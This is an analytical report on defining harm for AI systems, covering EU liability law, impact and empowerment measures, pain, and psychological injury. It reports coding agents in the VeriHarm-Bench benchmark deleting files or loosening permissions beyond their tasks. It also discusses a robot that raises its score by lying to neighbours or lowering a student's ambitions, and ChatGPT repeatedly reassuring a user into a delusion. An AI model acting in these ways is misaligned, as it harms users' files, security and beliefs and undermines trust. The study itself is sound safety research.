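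Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, propose a "Human Impact Scorecard" based on the capabilities approach of Sen and Nussbaum. An evaluator picks the capabilities that matter in a particular field, such as bodily health in medicine, and finds a separate measure for each. Jenkins and Nericcio advise evaluators to keep the field narrow. "Medical applications" is far too broad, whereas a single type of skin cancer has a known prognosis and effects on life expectancy.

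In one of their cases, a hospital must choose between two systems for detecting eye disease in diabetics. One kind of error leads to unnecessary treatment and the other delays needed treatment. A scorecard can show both effects, but an agent that has to choose must also weigh one against the other. A list with separate scales therefore needs exchange rates between its entries, and these are value judgements too.

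### A law that names psychological damage

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) lists the kinds of damage for which the maker of a defective product must pay. The list, in Article 6, consists of "death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health", damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Software counts as a product, and the directive's explanatory recitals confirm that this includes AI systems. The law applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026.

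Under the recitals, psychological damage counts only if a doctor has certified it, it affects the victim's general state of health, and it could require therapy or medical treatment. The recitals cite the World Health Organization's classification of diseases as a guide. A pedestrian frightened for an afternoon by a delivery robot would therefore have no claim for psychological damage, but one who developed a diagnosed anxiety disorder might. Discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses do not by themselves create liability under this directive, though other laws may cover them.

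A victim whose injury is on the list must also prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, although courts presume the causal link if the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect. Similarly, a machine could use a list to identify and grade a fracture, but it would still need a counterfactual or causal test to work out whether it was responsible. If a hospital robot were penalized for every broken bone it observed, it would have a reason to turn patients away.

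### Checking for one named harm at a time

The directive excludes data that people use even partly for work, so it would not cover much of the damage that AI agents do when they write and run code. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures that damage directly by looking for "harmful success", in which an agent completes a harmless task correctly but causes unintended harm along the way.

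In one example, a user asks an agent for a script that appends a second file to a first one and renumbers the lines. Running the script again must not add the same content twice. The agent's script merges the files correctly but then empties the second file, which the user never asked for, so that a repeat run has nothing to add. A penalty on lost reachability might be very small here, since the agent could probably rebuild the second file from the merged copy. A test that checks whether the second file still has its contents detects the harm.

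Chen and colleagues built their tests from 200 ordinary command-line tasks, each with an existing test of whether the agent had done the job. An agent first carried out the original task. A second model then studied what the agent had done, slightly reworded the request, and wrote a test for one specific harm. The new wording either left out a detail or gave the agent more freedom to handle problems by itself, but never asked for the harm. The agent then tried the reworded task without seeing either test. If it did not both complete the task and cause the harm, the second model used the result to revise the wording and the harm test, for up to five attempts in total.

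This produced 1,046 candidates. Two models scored them on criteria such as whether the harm was unintended and whether the test detected it correctly, and Chen and colleagues kept the best 150. They then tested four stronger agents that had not been used to build the benchmark.

| Agent | Task completed | Completed with harm | Completed without harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
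| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

About half of the 150 tasks involve deleting or truncating something. Over half involve acting on files the request didn't cover, and about a quarter involve loosening permissions. Many tasks fall into more than one group.

The average of 58.2 per cent shows that the stronger agents often make the same mistakes as weaker ones, and that a score for completing tasks would hide these mistakes. It does not measure how often the stronger agents do damage in everyday use, because every task in the benchmark had already led some weaker agent to cause the harm.

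Three people checked a sample of 25 of the 150 tasks. By majority vote, they judged 84 per cent valid, meaning that the request was realistic, the harm was unintended and the test worked. If the same share holds for the whole benchmark, about 24 tasks are flawed. Even if every agent had appeared to cause harm on all 24, the harm rate on the remaining tasks would still be about 50 per cent.

Naming the harm in advance makes the result easy to reproduce, since no one has to interpret the agent's behaviour afterwards. But each test checks for only one harm in the final state of the system, so it misses a permission that the agent loosened and later restored. The result is also only yes or no, so an emptied scratch file counts as much as a leaked password. Chen and colleagues suggest weighting harms by severity in future work.

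### How much the word should cover

Engineers assessing machine safety have traditionally concentrated on physical damage to people, property and the environment. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What?*, argue that for AI the list should also include psychological harm. They would leave out systemic harms, such as discrimination or the erosion of democracy, which affect whole communities.

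Fearnley and colleagues leave out these wider harms mainly for practical reasons. A safety assessment has to identify a risk, estimate its likelihood and severity, and judge whether it is acceptable. Systemic harms develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy, so testing a system's outputs reveals little about them. They also worry that a discipline responsible for every undesirable outcome would lose its focus. They assign the wider harms to "ethical AI", which includes safe AI.

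They consider psychological harm easier to assess because researchers already have tools for measuring distress. It also has a legal precedent: the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological". Several of their examples involve chatbots.

Fearnley and colleagues set a much lower threshold than the European directive. They define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, which includes passing frustration and sadness. They argue that requiring a diagnosis would separate the definition from what users experience. The frightened pedestrian therefore counts as harmed. The delivery robot may still be safe, because a safe system can pose an acceptable risk of harm. Habli, one of Fearnley's co-authors, uses the same idea in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, which defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the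 use of AI".

Separating harm from unacceptable risk is sensible, and a machine could do the same by recording a fright as a small harm and still making the delivery. But the boundary between psychological and systemic harm is less firm than the proposal requires. Fearnley and colleagues mention systems that denied care to vulnerable families or wrongly accused people of owing money, and they suppose that the victims suffered psychologically. If so, much of the discrimination they exclude returns to the list as psychological harm, because it distresses the people it affects.

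In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that the meaning of "safety" in AI has widened, without saying whether this is progress. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual widening of ideas related to harm. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by children against weaker children. It widened downward to include single or unintended acts, and outward to include adults at work and messages online. On their account, "safety" has widened downward from severe injury to everyday emotional wellbeing, and outward to social injustice and human extinction.

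They see benefits in this, because developers have to say which harms they have considered and assessors may notice risks that a narrow list would miss. They also see drawbacks, including disputes over what the field is for and the danger that so broad a term will give no guidance. John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher whom both papers quote, complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

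The two papers disagree about what traditional safety work covered. *Risk of What?* presents it as concerned mainly with physical harm and only marginally with psychological factors. Fearnley and Habli say that it already covered severe psychological injury, such as trauma. If they are right, the diagnosed damage in the European directive was already included, and only milder distress is new. The disagreement is then about how severe psychological harm must be to count, and a scale with several levels of severity would handle that better than including or excluding psychological harm as a whole.

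### The claim that no list can be complete

The standard objection to any list is that it will omit something. Armstrong and Levinstein illustrate this with a growing list of prohibitions for a machine told to cure cancer, and Young (2025) claims to prove in *What is Harm?* that such omissions are unavoidable.

The proof uses two quantities from information theory. H(O) is the entropy of the true classification of harm, O. It measures, in bits, how uncertain someone would be about whether a case is harmful before learning anything about it. I(O; I) is the mutual information between the true classification and the machine's specification, I, or how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem says that if the truth about harm is external to the specification, then

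I(O; I) < H(O)

so some uncertainty always remains. The proof sketch has two steps. Because O is external, it contains information that is not in I. Perfect capture would require I to determine O completely, which contradicts the first step.

The first step assumes what the theorem is meant to prove. By definition, H(O) − I(O; I) is the uncertainty about harm that remains once the specification is known. Saying that O contains information missing from I means that this remainder is greater than zero, which is the theorem itself. Young supports the step by comparing a specification to a map, which cannot contain everything about the territory, but an incomplete map can still show correctly which of a country's bridges are closed.

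A small example contradicts the theorem. Suppose a robot has four equally likely actions, exactly one of which crushes a worker's hand, and its specification lists that action as harmful. The entropy of the true classification is about 0.81 bits. The specification removes all of that entropy, although it contains no facts about hands or crushing.

Young also conjectures that if people attach different meanings to the word "harm", then H(O) is greater than zero, and so the specification must fall short. The last step does not follow, because a specification can capture all the information in a source whose entropy is above zero. For example, a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an accurate record of the toss captures the whole bit.

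Even a valid proof would apply equally to a formula for lost power or for counterfactual harm, so it would not be an objection to lists in particular. It also would not show that the omissions matter. Young proposes to rate systems by the ratio I(O; I)/H(O), but the classification has only two values, harmful and not harmful, so a specification that omits some bruises could have the same ratio as one that omits some deaths.

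The practical objection does not depend on the theorem. Young describes a robot that causes psychological harm while following all of its rules. Its defenders insist that it met its specification because psychological harm was not on the list. Real lists have had such gaps. MIT had to add psychological harm, child sexual exploitation, and damage to people's knowledge and beliefs to the ten categories it took from CSET. Young also describes a medical system that is told to minimize harm and must treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. Even a complete list of injuries would not settle whether the system should reduce total harm or help the person who is worst off.

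People can extend a list after each new kind of accident, but by then somebody has been hurt. Lindner and colleagues suggest a use for impact measures that might reveal some omissions earlier. The designer could treat a large impact as a signal that the agent should stop and ask for feedback, as well as penalizing the agent for it. An agent about to do something drastic that isn't on the list would then ask first, and the answer could become a new entry. This works only for harms that the impact measure detects. A robot arm that pinches someone painfully and lets go changes almost nothing about what anyone can do afterwards, so the agent would have no reason to ask.

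## Physical injuries that leave abilities intact

A painful pinch is bad for a person even if it has no further effects. *What it means for an event to harm* discusses the philosopher Ben Bradley's distinction between smoking and pain. Smoking is harmful because of its effects, such as lung cancer, whereas "just being in pain is harmful to the person experiencing it". A score based on lost abilities can count the effects of lung cancer, but it can count pain only if pain always takes some ability away.

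Everyday choices suggest that people also care about pain for its own sake. Dental patients often ask for a numbing injection before a short filling to avoid a few minutes of pain, although it makes it hard to chew or speak clearly for a few hours. If bodily harm were only lost ability, the injection would leave them worse off.

### Five injuries and four measures

The table scores five injuries that a hypothetical care robot might cause to the one person it looks after at home. The scores are this report's own illustration, made by applying the published formulas to invented numbers.

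Each time step is one day, and the discount factor is 0.99. The person can reach any of eight goals immediately, two of which need both hands. For the two measures of the robot's own options, each state specifies whether the person has the injury, and in half of the states the person does not. AUP has one auxiliary goal per state and averages the changes across those goals, as in the version that Krakovna and colleagues tested.

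The default for counterfactual harm is that the robot does nothing and the person lives another 1,000 comfortable days, worth 1 point each. A day with a broken wrist is worth 0.7 points, and a day with lasting pain is worth 0.6. A minute of severe pain cancels the value of one day.

| Injury | Relative reachability | AUP | Power lost (bits) | Counterfactual harm (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken wrist that heals in 42 days | 0.172 | 0.177 | 0.22 | 12.6 |
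| Severe pain for one minute | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lasting pain without disability | 0.500 | 0.505 | 0 | 400 |
| Painless death | 0.500 | 0.505 | 3.00 | 1,000 |
| Lost leg, with an equally good artificial one | 0.500 | 0.505 | 0 | 0 |

The broken wrist reduces power only slightly because it delays two goals by six weeks without ruling them out. Capability for each goal drops from 1 to 0.99⁴², or about 0.66, and recovers as the bone heals.

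Relative reachability and AUP give the same score to lasting pain, death and a lost leg with a good replacement, because each outcome permanently prevents the robot from reaching half of the model's states. A more detailed model would raise the score for death, because death rules out every state in which the person is alive. If the model did not record the person's condition, every number in these two columns would be 0.

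These two measures also penalize a permanent cure as much as lasting pain. If a robot operates on someone who has been in pain for years and ends the pain for good, it can no longer reach any state in which the person is in pain, so it incurs the same penalty of 0.500 or 0.505.

Only the counterfactual column ranks the injuries in roughly the order most people would, and it does so because the invented utilities already contain that ranking. If a day in pain were worth 1 point, like any other day, the 400 would become 0.

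### Why power does not register pain

The zero for lasting pain in the power column does not depend on the invented numbers. It follows in a few steps from Heitzig and Potham's formula. They do not discuss this case, so the derivation here is this report's own, and it leaves out delay and the starting state.

Suppose a person can bring about any of eight outcomes with certainty. Their power is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A robot then damages one of the person's nerves, so every outcome now comes with constant pain. The person can still bring about all eight outcomes, so their power is still 3 bits.

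Suppose the person could originally choose whether each outcome came with pain or comfort. This is realistic, since healthy people can hurt themselves. They then have 16 possible outcomes and log₂ 16 = 4 bits of power. Whether the robot forces pain or comfort on them, 8 outcomes remain and their power falls by 1 bit, to 3 bits.

The neutrality axiom is responsible for both results, since it ignores which goals a person can attain. Channel capacity gives the same figures.

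Defenders of the power view can reply that real pain distracts people and so lowers β, which measures how reliably someone picks the option they want. With eight options and a β of 3, power is 2.14 bits. If pain lowered β to 2.5, power would fall to 1.69 bits. This loss of 0.45 bits is about twice the table's figure for the broken wrist.

This reply works for pain that clouds the mind, but the score reflects only the clouding, not the pain itself. Suppose a strong painkiller removes the pain but leaves the patient equally muddled, with β still at 2.5. Power stays at 1.69 bits, so the score gives the robot no reason to offer the drug. The score also omits the pain of someone who has learned to work as well with a sore back as without one.

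Krakovna and colleagues point out that discounted reachability reflects the time needed to reach a state but not any reward lost on the way. Applied to a person, it would not register an arthritic hip that hurt at every step but didn't slow them down. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding a term for the lost reward, but the designer would then have to decide how much reward a painful step loses.

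### Scratches, operations and accepted risks

Salge and Polani defend the game companion that saved itself first and let the player take minor damage. They argue that it may be reasonable for the player to lose one life point and keep the companion, provided the companion correctly predicts that the shot will do no serious damage. They also imagine a robot that must either scratch one person or let every robot on Earth be destroyed. Under a strict reading of Asimov's laws, it would have to let the robots be destroyed, but Salge and Polani think some harms are too small to justify such a result.

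They suggest that empowerment over a long enough period could give the right trade-off, since the surviving robots would prevent many worse injuries. But a scratch that leaves someone able to do everything they could do before does not reduce their empowerment. A robot whose only goal was human empowerment would therefore inflict the scratch to save a single useful robot, or even to keep a door from closing. The game has a similar limitation. The companion looks only two steps ahead, so damage that cannot kill or hinder the player in that time does not affect the player's empowerment.

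The opposite error is to count help as harm. Suppose a bad hip keeps a patient from four of eight goals, which leaves 2 bits of power. A hip replacement puts all eight goals out of reach for 42 days, then makes them all attainable. On the day of the operation, the patient's power drops to 1.78 bits, a loss about as large as the one from the broken wrist. After eight days, the remaining delay is short enough that power exceeds 2 bits, and it eventually reaches 3. A robot that looks more than a few weeks ahead would therefore approve the operation.

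If the operation only relieved pain, the robot would advise against it however far ahead it looked. A patient who can already attain all eight goals would go from 3 bits to 1.78 during recovery and then back to 3, so the score would show a temporary loss and no gain.

Heitzig and Potham also consider whether a robot would give people the means to harm themselves. They expect it to weigh the power a person gains from having the means against the power the person might later lose, and to provide them only if it believes the person will most probably not use them for self-harm. They expect it to be even more reluctant to provide the means to harm others. They offer this as a hypothesis, without a formal analysis.

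In a rough calculation, a power saw that gave someone ten goals instead of eight would raise their power from 3 to 3.32 bits. A robot that simply averaged bits would hand over the saw as long as the chance of a fatal injury was below about one in ten. Heitzig and Potham's robot would be more careful, because their formula is averse to uncertainty and to drops in power over time. But even if the saw were certain to injure the person, the robot would have no reason to withhold it if the injury hurt without disabling them.

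This trade-off depends on what the person is likely to do, and consent doesn't separately affect it. A skier who accepts the risk of a broken wrist and then breaks it loses as much power as someone whose wrist a robot breaks without warning. The shortfall formula also ignores consent unless someone builds it into the utilities or the default. If the default is that the skier stays at home, a robot that drives them to the slope harms them whenever the injury outweighs the value of skiing.

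### Harm as a conflict with the will

Some philosophers also base harm on agency, but in ways that can include pain. Seana Shiffrin defines harms as conditions that create a serious gap or conflict between a person's will and their circumstances. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Seana Shiffrin, 'Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm'* suggest reading this to mean that harms keep people from getting what they want or acting as they want. Pain fits the definition because hardly anyone wants it. In the example with 16 outcomes, forced pain conflicts with most people's wills, while forced comfort does not.

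Shiffrin also denies that a large enough benefit cancels a harm. In one example, a man called Wealthy drops gold bricks from a balloon as gifts, and one of them breaks Unlucky's arm. The brick, which Unlucky would not otherwise have received, may leave him better off overall. Under the shortfall formula he would then not have been harmed, but Shiffrin holds that he can seek damages. On this view, causing a lesser harm is generally permissible to prevent a greater one, as when a rescuer breaks a drowning person's arm, but not to provide a pure benefit. So a care robot could not make up for breaking someone's wrist by improving their finances.

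The lecture notes include the objection that Wealthy could have killed someone, and that the case is less clear without that risk. They also raise the question of whether Shiffrin's definition makes it impossible for people to harm themselves voluntarily.

Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, argues that a condition can harm someone without conflicting with their will. Masochists harm themselves although their condition agrees with their will. A severely depressed man may want nothing at all, so a broken arm cannot conflict with his will, but breaking his arm still harms him. Mice probably have no will, but people can harm them too. Conversely, a parent who tells a child to stop playing in the mud frustrates the child's will without harming the child.

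Goal-attainment power handles Bob's case better than Shiffrin's definition does. The score depends on how well Bob could attain each possible goal if he had that goal, so his broken arm counts as harm even if he has no goals. But because the score doesn't depend on what people actually want, it handles pain worse than Shiffrin's definition does.

All four measures in the table miss the harm in another of Rabenberg's cases. Someone breaks your arm while you are unconscious and then restores it to its original state. Rabenberg judges that the break harmed you and the repair benefited you. If a robot planned both steps and finished before you woke, you would feel no pain and miss no opportunity, and the robot would lose no options. Each measure would be zero for the whole sequence. It is unclear how much this should worry a designer, because a patient may reasonably object to such treatment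 as a violation even if it did no harm.

A simpler way to include pain is to count an event as harming someone if it causes them to be in a bad state. Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm* lists this causal account as one of the two most prominent views, alongside the counterfactual one. Rabenberg objects to a version of it with a case in which your arm has been torn off and a magician gives you a new one that hurts when you raise it above your head. The new arm is in a bad state, but the magician has not harmed you by providing it. For a care robot that fits artificial limbs, the power score and the shortfall formula both give the more sensible answer, as long as the new arm is better than none.

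Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* counts both a loss of well-being and the presence of ill-being as harms. Lasting pain can be both, and someone who has been in pain since birth suffers ill-being without having lost any well-being. Critics object that the account fails to identify death as a harm. A dead person feels no pain and, if death is the end of existence, has no level of well-being to compare with the earlier one. Unruh has since defended the account against these critics.

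### Painless death

A measure of ability suits death better than any other case. Hanser (2005), in *Where's the Harm in Dying?*, argues that people suffer harm in dying because they lose their vital powers, the basic powers on which all their others depend. He models this on blindness, which is a harm because sight is an important human good, even if the person's life happens to go better afterwards. By the same reasoning, losing a leg is a harm even if an artificial leg later restores everything the person could do. The zeros in the table's last row would then combine a harm and a benefit of equal size.

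Hanser's account also has a clear implication for cases of preemption, like that of the military drone. If a killer shoots a man whom hired gunmen would have shot later that day, the man still suffers a serious harm, because he loses vital powers that were good for him to have.

Painless death is a great harm both on Hanser's account and under the power score, but the two measure it differently. Under the score, someone with eight possible outcomes loses 3 bits by dying, while a nearly paralysed patient with only two loses 1 bit. A robot using the score would therefore have a weaker reason to protect the patient's life, unless its designer gave extra weight to people with little power. Hanser thinks that almost everyone suffers about the same harm in dying, and his account supports the common belief that killing one person is as wrong as killing another. Someone whom a robot confines to just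 one of eight outcomes also loses 3 bits under the score, so the confinement counts as much as death for as long as it lasts.

The two approaches differ most over a man trapped in a burning car who begs for a painless death before the flames reach him. Hanser regards killing him as a serious harm, justified by the greater benefit of sparing him a horribly painful death. Under the shortfall formula, killing him is not a harm, because burning would have been worse for him. On the power score, killing him early brings no gain and removes the 1 bit of power he has while he can still choose between calling out and staying silent.

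Hanser explains the harm of death and blindness as a loss of abilities, but he gives a separate explanation for pain. He says that a hard kick in the shin is bad because it puts the person in a bad state.

### Longer horizons, finer descriptions and weighted goals

One could defend a measure of ability by having it include later losses. Lasting pain can ruin sleep and keep people from exercising, and both may eventually reduce abilities that the score tracks. The measure would then capture some of the harm of chronic pain, but it would still miss a minute of agony with no after-effects and treat a painful condition that never disables anyone as harmless.

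A more detailed description of the world lets a model represent pain but does not make it count as bad. Suppose the model records ten levels of pain, from none to severe, and the person can combine any of them with any of eight activities, giving 80 possible outcomes. If a robot made comfort impossible, 72 outcomes would remain and the person would lose 0.15 bits. If it made pain impossible, 8 would remain and the person would lose 3.32 bits. The extra detail makes matters worse, because the robot would now protect people's ability to suffer more than their ability to be comfortable.

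Weighting the goals is more promising. Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing the plain sum over goals with an expected value, using the probability that a person has each goal. Suppose that in the example with 16 outcomes, the comfortable outcomes have 95 per cent of the probability and the painful ones have 5 per cent. If the robot forces pain on the person, the weighted sum falls from 1 to 0.05, a loss of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. If it forces comfort on them, the sum falls to 0.95, a loss of 0.07 bits. The two losses are no longer tied at 1 bit, so the robot has a strong reason not to cause pain.

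Similar weighting would help relative reachability. If the comfortable states had a total weight of 0.9 and the painful ones 0.1, inflicting lasting pain would incur a penalty of 0.9 and curing it a penalty of 0.1. The cure would incur no penalty only if the painful states had zero weight.

This repair makes a value judgement by counting goals in proportion to how common they are, even though the probabilities are only facts about what people tend to want. It therefore gives up the neutrality from which Heitzig and Potham derived their formula. It also gives little weight to the losses of people with unusual goals. If playing the violin has a weight of one in a thousand, a hand injury that ends a violinist's career causes a loss of about 0.001 bits through that goal.

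Probabilities also don't measure how strongly people want something. If 95 per cent of people would choose to be free of an itch and 95 per cent would choose to be free of agony, a lasting itch and lasting agony both score 4.32 bits. To score them differently, the robot would need to know how much people would give up to escape each one, which is the kind of information a utility function contains.

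Heitzig and Potham also suggest adjusting the weights as the robot learns about a particular person, which could solve the problem in the violinist's case. The faster the robot learned, the more it would behave like an assistant serving that person's wishes. But patients who have lived with pain for years may stop pursuing goals that require being free of it. The robot would then give less weight to the comfortable outcomes and count the pain as a smaller loss. Measures of ability were supposed to avoid this problem, where an injury counts for less once the person gets used to it.

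### An experiment to separate pain from lost ability

The grid worlds used to test AUP and relative reachability contain nobody who can feel pain, and neither does Salge and Polani's room with the laser. Testing the power view would require people who have experienced both pain and disability. Researchers could ask them to choose between a future without pain in which they can no longer do two of eight regular activities, and a future with constant moderate pain in which they can still do all eight. The power score predicts that everyone will choose the pain, because losing two activities lowers the score by 0.42 bits and pain does not change it. Varying the number of lost activities would show how much ability people would give up to be free of pain.

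Defenders of the score could object that the pain would also make people less capable. The researchers would need to measure how often participants make mistakes while in pain, then offer them a drug that stops the pain but causes just as many mistakes. The score rates these two conditions as equal. If participants had no preference between them, the result would be consistent with the claim that pain matters to people only through what it stops them from doing. If they preferred the drug, the researchers could increase its side effects until the preference disappeared, and the extra loss of power at that point would measure how much the score leaves out. Philosophers who do not think that harm depends on preferences could still dispute the result.

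## Psychological injury

Fear, grief and humiliation resemble pain in that people mind them even when they can still do everything they could before. Other psychological injuries affect a person's goals, choices and beliefs, which makes them harder to assess correctly with a measure of ability. Such a measure can fail for three reasons. The machine's description of the world may leave out the person's state of mind. The injury may change what the person wants, so the machine measures the person's ability against the altered goals. Or the person may keep all their options but no longer believe in them or use them.

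### Feelings that the model leaves out

A robot that chases someone down a corridor for a minute and then stops has terrified them without removing any options. If the robot's model records the world once a day, it would not record the fear even if it had a variable for it, because the fear would pass before the next entry. Fear that lasts long enough to be recorded raises the same problem as bodily pain, because the neutral power score treats being forced to be calm as just as great a loss as being forced to be terrified.

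A measure of ability detects terror when it changes what someone does afterwards. If a person could achieve eight goals but is now too frightened to leave home, which rules out three of them, their power falls from 3 bits to 2.32. If someone equally frightened still goes out and can achieve all eight, their power stays at 3 bits.

Humiliation depends on what other people think. If a robot ridicules a trainee in front of colleagues, Heitzig and Potham's score can count the injury, as long as "having my colleagues' respect" is on the list of possible goals. With eight goals on the list, losing this one lowers the trainee's score by 0.19 bits, the same as losing the ability to whistle. A model that describes only objects and their positions cannot represent this goal.

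The score treats grief even more strangely. "My sister is alive" is also a possible goal, so the score drops when the sister dies. For someone with 64 goals, losing that one lowers the score by 0.02 bits, and losing four more that need her company brings the total drop to 0.12 bits. But the score drops at the moment of her death, whether or not the person has heard. If a machine mistakenly tells someone that their living sister has died, every goal is still intact and the score doesn't change, although the person grieves until somebody corrects the error.

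### When the injury changes what someone wants

Suppose a student wants to become a surgeon and has at best a 30 per cent chance. Her utility is 1 if she gets the career she wants and 0 if she does not, so her attainable utility is 0.3. An AI tutor then belittles her work for months, until she wants only a clerical job that she has a 90 per cent chance of getting. Her attainable utility, calculated with her new goal, is now 0.9, so the tutor has tripled it by lowering her ambitions.

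A designer could have the machine keep using her old goal. But attainable utility measures what she could achieve with the best possible policy, and her best chance of becoming a surgeon is still 30 per cent, so the score would not change. The loss appears only if the machine predicts what she will actually do. If she never applies to medical school, her chance falls from 30 per cent to zero.

Heitzig and Potham's basic score avoids the false gain because it counts every possible goal, whether or not the person has it. With their recommended exponent, each goal contributes the square of the student's chance of attaining it, which is 0.09 for surgery and 0.81 for clerical work. The tutor changes neither figure as long as the student would still work as hard for either goal if she wanted it. A robot guided by this score would therefore have no incentive either to discourage her or to avoid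 discouraging her.

The most promising fix for the problem with pain was to weight each goal by the probability that she has it, but this removes even the limited protection described above. Suppose the robot starts with weights of 0.9 for surgery and 0.1 for clerical work, and reverses them after the months of tutoring. The weighted sum rises from 0.162 to 0.738, a gain of 2.19 bits. A robot that both learns and influences what people want can therefore raise its score by teaching them to want less.

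Fixing the weights before the tutor starts would remove this incentive, but people also change their goals for good reasons. If honest advice leads the student to discover that she would rather teach, a robot with fixed weights would go on protecting her chances in surgery. Honest advice and belittling both move weight from one goal to another, so the calculation does not distinguish them. Counting one change as an injury and the other as growth would require an account of how a person's goals ought to form.

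### Options that a person no longer uses

Suppose a care robot takes over whenever an elderly man is slow. He comes to believe he can do only two of the eight things he used to do for himself, and he stops trying to do the other six, though he still could.

The man's channel capacity remains at 3 bits, since he could still do all eight things. His goal-attainment power falls to 1 bit, because it depends on how he would behave if he wanted each thing, and an accurate model of him predicts that he would not try six of them. Goal-attainment power has an advantage over channel capacity here, because it falls by 2 bits, as much as if paralysis had taken those six abilities away.

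The advantage depends on the model of his behaviour. A model fitted to the average person would predict that he tries, so the measure would show no loss. The score also depends on why he is inactive. If he has stopped wanting to do the six things but would still do them whenever he wanted to, his power stays at 3 bits. Depression often takes away both interest and confidence, and the score would count only the lost confidence.

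Dependence can even look like an improvement. Suppose a woman can attain four goals alone and eight with an AI assistant, and after a year of constant use she can attain only two alone. While the assistant works, she has 3 bits of power at both the beginning and the end of the year. The change shows only during an outage, when she has 1 bit instead of 2. If the assistant is down one day in a hundred, the loss averages 0.01 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot should assume a small risk of its own failure. That would include this loss in the robot's calculations, but the loss would hardly be large enough to affect the robot's choices.

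### Loss of control and distress

The best argument for measuring psychological injury through ability is that losing control is itself distressing. In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave one group of dogs electric shocks that the dogs could stop by pressing a panel. Each dog in another group received the same shocks as a partner in the first but could not stop them. When the experimenters later put the dogs in a box where jumping a barrier would end the shocks, most of those that had lacked control failed to escape. Because the two groups had received equal shocks, counting painful events would not have distinguished them, but measuring their control over the shocks would have.

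Seligman and Maier proposed that the animals had learned that nothing they did mattered, and called this learned helplessness. Seligman later extended the idea to people, and Salge and Polani connect that argument with low empowerment.

In 1978 Seligman, with Lyn Abramson and John Teasdale, revised the theory of learned helplessness and argued that the effect on people depends on how they explain their lack of control. People who blame something lasting and general about themselves fare worse than people who blame bad luck. Two people with equally little control can therefore get the same score but suffer very differently.

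In 2016 Maier and Seligman went further and concluded that the original theory had the learning backwards. Passivity is the default, unlearned reaction to a prolonged bad experience. Animals learn that they have control, and the brain regions that detect control then suppress the passive reaction. On this account the damage requires a bad experience as well as a lack of control. An ability score doesn't measure whether experiences are good or bad, so it would fall just as far for someone who receives random pleasant surprises as for someone who receives random shocks, even though the two seem unlikely to be equally injured.

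The experimental evidence on empowerment itself is thin. Salge and Polani cite a study by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith (2013) on frustration. In that study, people with little empowerment also did worse at the control task, so their frustration may have come from failing rather than from the lack of control.

Heitzig and Potham's model of imperfect choice offers firmer support. If terror lowers β, the reliability of a person's choices, from 3 to 2 when they have eight options, their power falls from 2.14 bits to 1.08 for as long as the terror lasts. The model also sensibly implies that someone in distress should be offered fewer options. The best number drops from about 19 to about six as β falls, and making that cut would raise the frightened person's power from 0.69 bits to 1.09. The robot would therefore have a reason to simplify choices for people who are upset and to avoid upsetting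 people just before they choose. It would have no such reason if the person stayed clear-headed while terrified.

### False beliefs that raise the score

A measure based on what people can attain can also favour deceiving them. Heitzig and Potham admit that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour when true beliefs would leave them less able to reach their goals. They expect this to happen when people each respond sensibly to the others but all end up with a poor result, though they present this as a hypothesis and do not analyse it formally.

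A shared well could produce such a case. Two neighbours can each attain eight goals if both draw sparingly, but only four if both draw freely, because the water runs low. Each would draw freely if they learned that the other never checks the level. A robot falsely tells each neighbour that the other checks every day and will stop sharing if the level drops. Both then draw sparingly, so each has 3 bits of power instead of 2.

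The score has no term for the lie. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether this is undesirable, just as they are unsure about the disabled destroy button, and in the example both neighbours end up with more water. But the neighbours believe something untrue about each other, they did not agree to the arrangement, and it lasts only as long as they don't discuss it with each other. Most people who discovered that a household robot had managed them in this way would feel wronged, even if they had more water as a result.

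Heitzig and Potham propose to remedy this by penalizing the robot for the distance between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot's own model predicts. Suppose each neighbour thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the other checks the well, while the robot's model predicts a 10 per cent chance. The gap is 2.54 bits when measured as relative entropy, a standard way of comparing two sets of probabilities. The lie gives each neighbour 1 bit of power, so the robot has no incentive to tell it once the penalty for each bit of false belief exceeds about 0.4 bits of power.

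This penalty covers only beliefs about other people's behaviour, so a robot could still mislead people about the world or about themselves. It also judges those beliefs against the robot's own model, so it would not penalize a delusion that the robot shared. Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training could produce convenient but inaccurate models and lead to "wishful thinking".

### Three weeks with ChatGPT

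Allan Brooks, a recruiter living near Toronto, asked ChatGPT in May 2025 to explain the number pi. Over the next 21 days he talked with it for more than 300 hours and came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, draws on the full transcript, in which Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT produced over a million. Brooks asked more than 50 times whether any of it was real, and each time the answer reassured him. He skipped meals, neglected his work and wrote to warn security agencies. He stopped believing the theory after describing it to Google's chatbot Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to zero.

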